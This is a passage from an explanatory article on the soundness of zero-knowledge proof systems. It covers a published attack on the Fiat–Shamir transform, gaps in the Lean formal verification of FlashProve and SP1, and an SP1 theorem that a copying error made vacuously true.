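Testing for these bugs requires a prover that cheats. *Arguzz* (2025) presents a tool that generates test programs, injects faults into the virtual machine while it runs them, and looks for wrong executions that still verify. zkSecurity instead tests whether honest runs work, and has found seven bugs in the zkVMs SP1, Pico and OpenVM. Some of these bugs can leave an honest contractor unable to prove a compliant payment, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that a payment broke the rules.

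### An attack on Fiat–Shamir itself

Plonky3 and the six systems that OtterSec broke applied the Fiat–Shamir transform incorrectly. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Soukhanov published an attack that works even when the transform is implemented correctly. It applies to a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer using sumcheck.

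Under the transform, the random test point is the output of a hash function, which a program can compute. Khovratovich and his colleagues built a program that computes the prover's commitment and its hash as part of its own run, so it has the test point before it produces its output. It then produces a false output that passes the check at that point.

Suppose the prover claims that the program's two outputs are 0 and 0. The verifier takes the line through these values at X = 0 and X = 1 and checks it at the test point, say X = 10, where it equals 0. The malicious program actually outputs −10 and −9. The line through those values is X − 10, which also equals 0 at X = 10, so the check passes.

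They showed that such a program exists for every choice of hash function. They also showed how to turn any program into one that gives the same answer on every input but lets an attacker prove a false output of their choice. Testing the program's answers therefore can't reveal the tampering.

The attack doesn't affect the interactive version of the protocol, which is still sound because a live verifier picks the point after the program is fixed, so no program can compute it in advance. Nor does the attack contradict the standard security argument for Fiat–Shamir, which treats the hash as a perfectly random function that no program contains. The attacker also has to design the program, so the contractor can't carry out the attack if the company writes F and its circuit. If the contractor supplies them, the company has to read the code and be suspicious of any part that computes the proof system's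 own hash function. The proof system could also use a hash function too complex for any permitted program to compute.

### What FlashProve's Lean proofs cover

A formal proof in Lean can rule out many errors of reasoning, but only for the object it describes. FlashProve's team proved that its protocol has completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The release contains two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow. According to Help Net Security, it has been proved in Lean to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ for everyday use and has no formal guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean version on every test proof.

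That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two verifiers can agree on every test and still differ on a proof built to exploit a bug. OtterSec points out that randomly damaged proofs rarely fool even a faulty verifier, since a forger has to solve for exactly the right values. An auditor with three model replies to check and no deadline that day could run the slow verifier instead of relying on the agreement.

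No part of the prover has been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a false statement pass a sound verifier, but it could leak the weights, which stay hidden only if the prover adds its random masks correctly. The provider has more reason to worry about such a leak than the auditor does.

Anthropic warns that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper, and the release includes an interactive viewer for this. Infobae reports that the company included statements for people to audit because Claude had contributed to the optimisation. This division of labour is sensible because Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it but can't detect when a valid proof is about the wrong claim.

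*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct used Lean to check a 30-page paper about its own proof system. Reviewers read the English and Lean statements side by side, while Claude wrote the proofs. The work revealed that one protocol had a weaker form of zero knowledge than the paper claimed.

### Cairo and SP1

The Lean work on Cairo that Gabbay cites, by Avigad and colleagues in 2021, covers the equations that represent a program's execution, while FlashProve's theorems cover the protocol that proves such equations. Neither result would automatically protect another team's software. One of the six systems that OtterSec broke was Cairo-M, a separate proof system for Cairo programs. The flaw was in its use of Fiat–Shamir, which no theorem about the equations would cover.

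SP1 has had the closest outside scrutiny. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 processor instructions against the official RISC-V model. In a review for the Ethereum Foundation, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

One of the missing eleven was SLTI, which tests whether a number is less than a constant. A compiler might well use it to check "amount below 501". Because of a copying error, the theorem about SLTI assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem and would have done so even if the circuit had been wrong. The circuit was correct, and a proper proof was easy once someone had fixed the copying error.

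Other theorems, for loading 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, incorrectly described the loading of a single byte, and their proofs were also unfinished. The lowest byte of 1,240 is 216, so a machine that worked that way could read a payment over the limit as one well below it. Three more instructions had no theorem at all.

SP1 also failed two of the 64 official RISC-V test programs. One failure involved a jump instruction that should clear the last bit of its target address. SP1 didn't clear it, so the prover crashed on some valid programs. The Lean theorem's assumptions excluded this case. Succinct fixed the instruction in version 6.1.0.

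After that discovery, Alex Hicks had a language model list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether the assumptions were reasonable. This revealed the contradiction in SLTI and the byte-loading errors. A company could review the rules for its own agent in the same way, as long as a person then checks the findings.

| Project | What the Lean proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
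| FlashProve | The protocol and the slow verifier | The C++ verifier and the prover |
| Cairo (2021) | The equations for program execution | The software that proves and checks them |
| SP1 (2025) | 51 instructions, one step at a time | Memory, the links between tables and recursion |

Another SP1 project in Lean, listed on the package index Reservoir, proves its soundness theorems using no unproved assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones. The 2025 project had four such assumptions, including that a memory-protection feature was switched off.

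Theorems about single instructions would have missed most of the disclosed bugs, which were in recursion, hashing and the handling of input. Theorems like those for SP1 might have missed even RISC Zero's confusion of two registers, because they assume that the values in the table match the registers, and the bug violated that assumption.
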